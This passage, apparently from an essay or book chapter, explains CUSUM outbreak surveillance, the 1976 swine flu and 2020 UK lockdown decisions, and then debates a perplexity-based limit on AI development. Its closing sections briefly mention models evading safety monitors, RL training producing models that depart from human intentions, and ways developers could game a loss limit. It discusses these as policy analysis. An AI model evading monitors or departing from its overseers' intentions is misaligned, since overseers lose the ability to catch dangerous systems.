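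The clinic's count has a standard deviation of 10. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a count exceeds 100, the logarithm in step 3 is z²/2 − (z − 1)²/2, which simplifies to z − 0.5.

Wald's test ends with a verdict, but a new disease can arrive after that. Outbreak surveillance therefore often uses a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which starts at zero and never falls below it:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

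The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually midway between the normal mean and the outbreak mean the analyst wants to detect, as *Surveillance of Community Outbreaks of Respiratory Tract Infections Based on House-Call Visits* explains. For the clinic, k is 0.5, so the chart adds up the same quantities as Wald's test. In the next table, h is 3, and a disease arrives in week 4 with four cases, after which the number of cases doubles every three weeks.

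| Week | Fevers | z | z − 0.5 | Wald's total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 91 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.6, no outbreak | 0 |
| 4 | 107 | 0.7 | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| 5 | 103 | 0.3 | −0.2 | | 0 |
| 6 | 114 | 1.4 | 0.9 | | 0.9 |
| 7 | 108 | 0.8 | 0.3 | | 1.2 |
| 8 | 117 | 1.7 | 1.2 | | 2.4 |
| 9 | 113 | 1.3 | 0.8 | | 3.2, alarm |

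In week 3, Wald's test correctly concludes that there is no outbreak and stops, which is one week too early to be useful. The CUSUM raises the alarm in week 9, when the disease is causing about 13 fevers a week. By then, no single count has reached 120, the usual limit of two standard deviations.

The next table compares three values of h. It assumes normally distributed noise, except in the last column, which leaves noise out:

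| h | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a lasting rise of 10 fevers | Alarm for a disease that starts with one case and doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | week 5 |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 | week 5 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 | week 6 |

Raising the CUSUM threshold h from 3 to 5 delays detection of the steady rise by four weeks and of the exponential by only one, though cases double in that week. A limit on single counts with the same false alarm rate as the CUSUM at h = 3 would take 12 weeks to detect the steady rise, compared with the CUSUM's 6.4. The CUSUM has less of an advantage for a fast exponential, because most of the evidence arrives in the last doubling.

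Studies of surveillance systems find the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. In *Use of Binary Cumulative Sums and Moving Averages*, which looks for clusters of hospital infections, simulated charts went an average of 427 bacterial samples between false alarms and took about 20 samples to detect an outbreak. Raising the design's α from 0.1 to 0.2 or more shortened the gap between false alarms from 184–306 samples to 55–88. With simulated flu data, *Detection of influenza-like illness aberrations by directly monitoring Pearson residuals* reduced false alarms from 3.6% to 1.1% by raising the threshold of another method, but this caused a long delay when the signal was weak. The CUSUMs in that comparison usually missed weak epidemics, so CUSUM is not always the best choice.

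The baseline needs as much care as the threshold. *Epidemiology of pertussis in Alberta, Canada 2004–2015* uses a CUSUM to find outbreak years of whooping cough, but compares each year with an average that includes that year. An outbreak therefore raises its own baseline, which makes it harder to detect.

### Swine flu in 1976

On 4 February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests found a swine virus that scientists believed was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Laboratories confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests later suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught the virus. Searches outside the base found no spread. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

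Vaccination began on 1 October, but the epidemic never came. The program stopped on 16 December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine and some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later studies attributed about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations to the program, or roughly 450 in all.

That outcome doesn't show that the decision in March was wrong. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported in their 1978 history of the program that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans. If vaccination could prevent half the deaths in a similar one, the program would save 700 lives on average at 2% and 7,000 at 20%. At $135 million, that is a cost of $193,000 or $19,000 per life, respectively. In 1972 the US road safety agency had valued a life at about $200,000, so buying the vaccine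 was a reasonable bet even for the experts who thought a pandemic unlikely.

Injecting the vaccine was a separate decision that could have waited. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised the government on vaccines, raised the possibility of stockpiling in March. The serious objection was that influenza might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate. If cases doubled every week, there would be 64 times as many at the end of a six-week campaign as at the start.

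But by October the virus had caused no known outbreak for almost eight months, including the southern hemisphere's winter. If a coming pandemic had an 80% chance of causing a known outbreak by then, the absence of one lowered the probability of a pandemic from 2–20% to about 0.4–5%. At the lower end, vaccination would save only about 140 lives on average, and a rare side effect could cancel much of that benefit. The program had no date or condition for reconsidering, which Neustadt and Fineberg counted among its main faults. Starting the program looks like a better decision than continuing it without a review.

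### Britain in February and March 2020

Britain confirmed its first COVID-19 cases on 31 January 2020. By 27 February the government's scientific advisers were working with a worst-case scenario in which 80% of people caught the virus and 1% of those died, or over 500,000 deaths. Even a 10% chance of that outcome meant 50,000 expected deaths, enough to justify spending heavily on tests and protective equipment immediately. Closing schools and businesses was much harder to justify, because Britain had found few cases and might still have contained them.

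Italy locked down on 9 March, with hospitals in the north overwhelmed. On 12 March the British government told people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days and stopped most testing outside hospitals. On 16 March it advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and researchers at Imperial College London published a projection of about 250,000 deaths even if Britain took moderate measures to slow the virus. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

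Officials still disagreed about how fast cases were doubling, but either estimate led to the same decision. In a week, infections would grow 2.4-fold if they doubled every five and a half days and fivefold if they doubled every three. The better arguments for waiting to lock down were that people might tire of restrictions, the epidemic might return in winter, and closures would harm children and the economy. These concerns were reasonable, but another week of case counts could not resolve them, and infections would keep multiplying during that week.

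Edward Knock and colleagues estimated in 2021 that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, with an interval of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. Britain's Covid inquiry cited a similar reduction in 2025 and called February "a lost month". The statistician Simon Wood argues that infections were probably already falling before 23 March, which would mean the lockdown itself had less effect. People did cut their contacts after 16 March, which may explain why the week's delay is estimated to have doubled deaths rather than increased them fivefold. The delay was a mistake given what officials knew by 16 March, whether or not Wood is right.

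### Thresholds fixed in advance

Each early point in a growing series has a plausible explanation other than exponential growth, such as wider testing or a single unusual cluster. People who judge the points one at a time can accept every explanation and never act. If officials double their threshold for acting each time cases reach it, cases double again during each delay. Someone who expects a takeoff can make the opposite mistake and count every high point as confirmation. Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents both mistakes, because nobody yet knows whether the next point will support acting or waiting.

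Disease surveillance does this routinely. *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks* requires the analyst to specify the background rate, the size of increase to detect and the acceptable rate of false alarms. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* sets its CUSUM to give one false alarm every 52 weeks.

A threshold for action must also allow for the time the response takes. If a response takes time w to work and cases double every T, the threshold should be the dangerous level divided by 2^(w/T). If hospitals can treat 8,000 patients and restrictions take three weeks to reduce admissions, the threshold is 1,000 patients when numbers double weekly, but only about 60 when they double every three days. Such a low threshold will cause more false alarms, but that may still be better than responding too late.

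The plan should state exactly what to measure, who measures it, what action follows and when to stop. It also needs a rule for changes in measurement, because a change like METR's new set of tasks could push an unchanged model over the threshold. Overrides are sometimes necessary, but whoever makes one should have to give a reason that wasn't known when the threshold was set.

### A limit on pretraining loss

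On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed thresholds of this kind for AI development in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity (e raised to the power of the pretraining loss), agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross those limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

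An advantage of limiting the level of loss is that developers needn't agree on the trend, which affects only when a model would reach the limit. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but it isn't clear how long that pace will last. Suppose the limit were 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 in November. A public model would reach it in about five months at the recent pace and in 13 months at the average pace since GPT-4o.

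The proposal doesn't yet include such a number. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The milestone for lifting it is also undecided. Until developers settle these questions, they can reinterpret each new model.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that he welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. First, loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), developers could adjust their training at almost no cost to make the measured loss worse without weakening the model.

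Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick this obvious, but perhaps not subtler ones.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections because the limit could increase the danger it was meant to contain. Lorica notes that developers could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen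 and colleagues add that a developer who later broke the limit, or waited until it ended, could apply those unused methods all at once and catch up quickly.

It is uncertain how much time a limit would gain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that a limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, and only if results from open-weight models apply to the leading private ones. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the limit, because a temporary delay is harmful only if faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained. They would prefer a limit that also restricts research on better pretraining methods and has an independent party judge compliance.

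Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes Kaplan's alternative, in which developers would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. This would make it harder to get around the limit by shifting effort from one kind of training to another.

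Developers who use several measures need a rule for when the measures disagree. Suppose three independent measures each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If developers stop when any one measure crosses its threshold, they miss 0.8% of dangerous models but needlessly stop 14% of safe ones. If they wait for all three, they stop almost no safe models but miss 49% of dangerous ones. Real measures are not fully independent, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller. A developer who thinks missing a dangerous model would be far worse than an unnecessary pause should stop when the first measure crosses its threshold.
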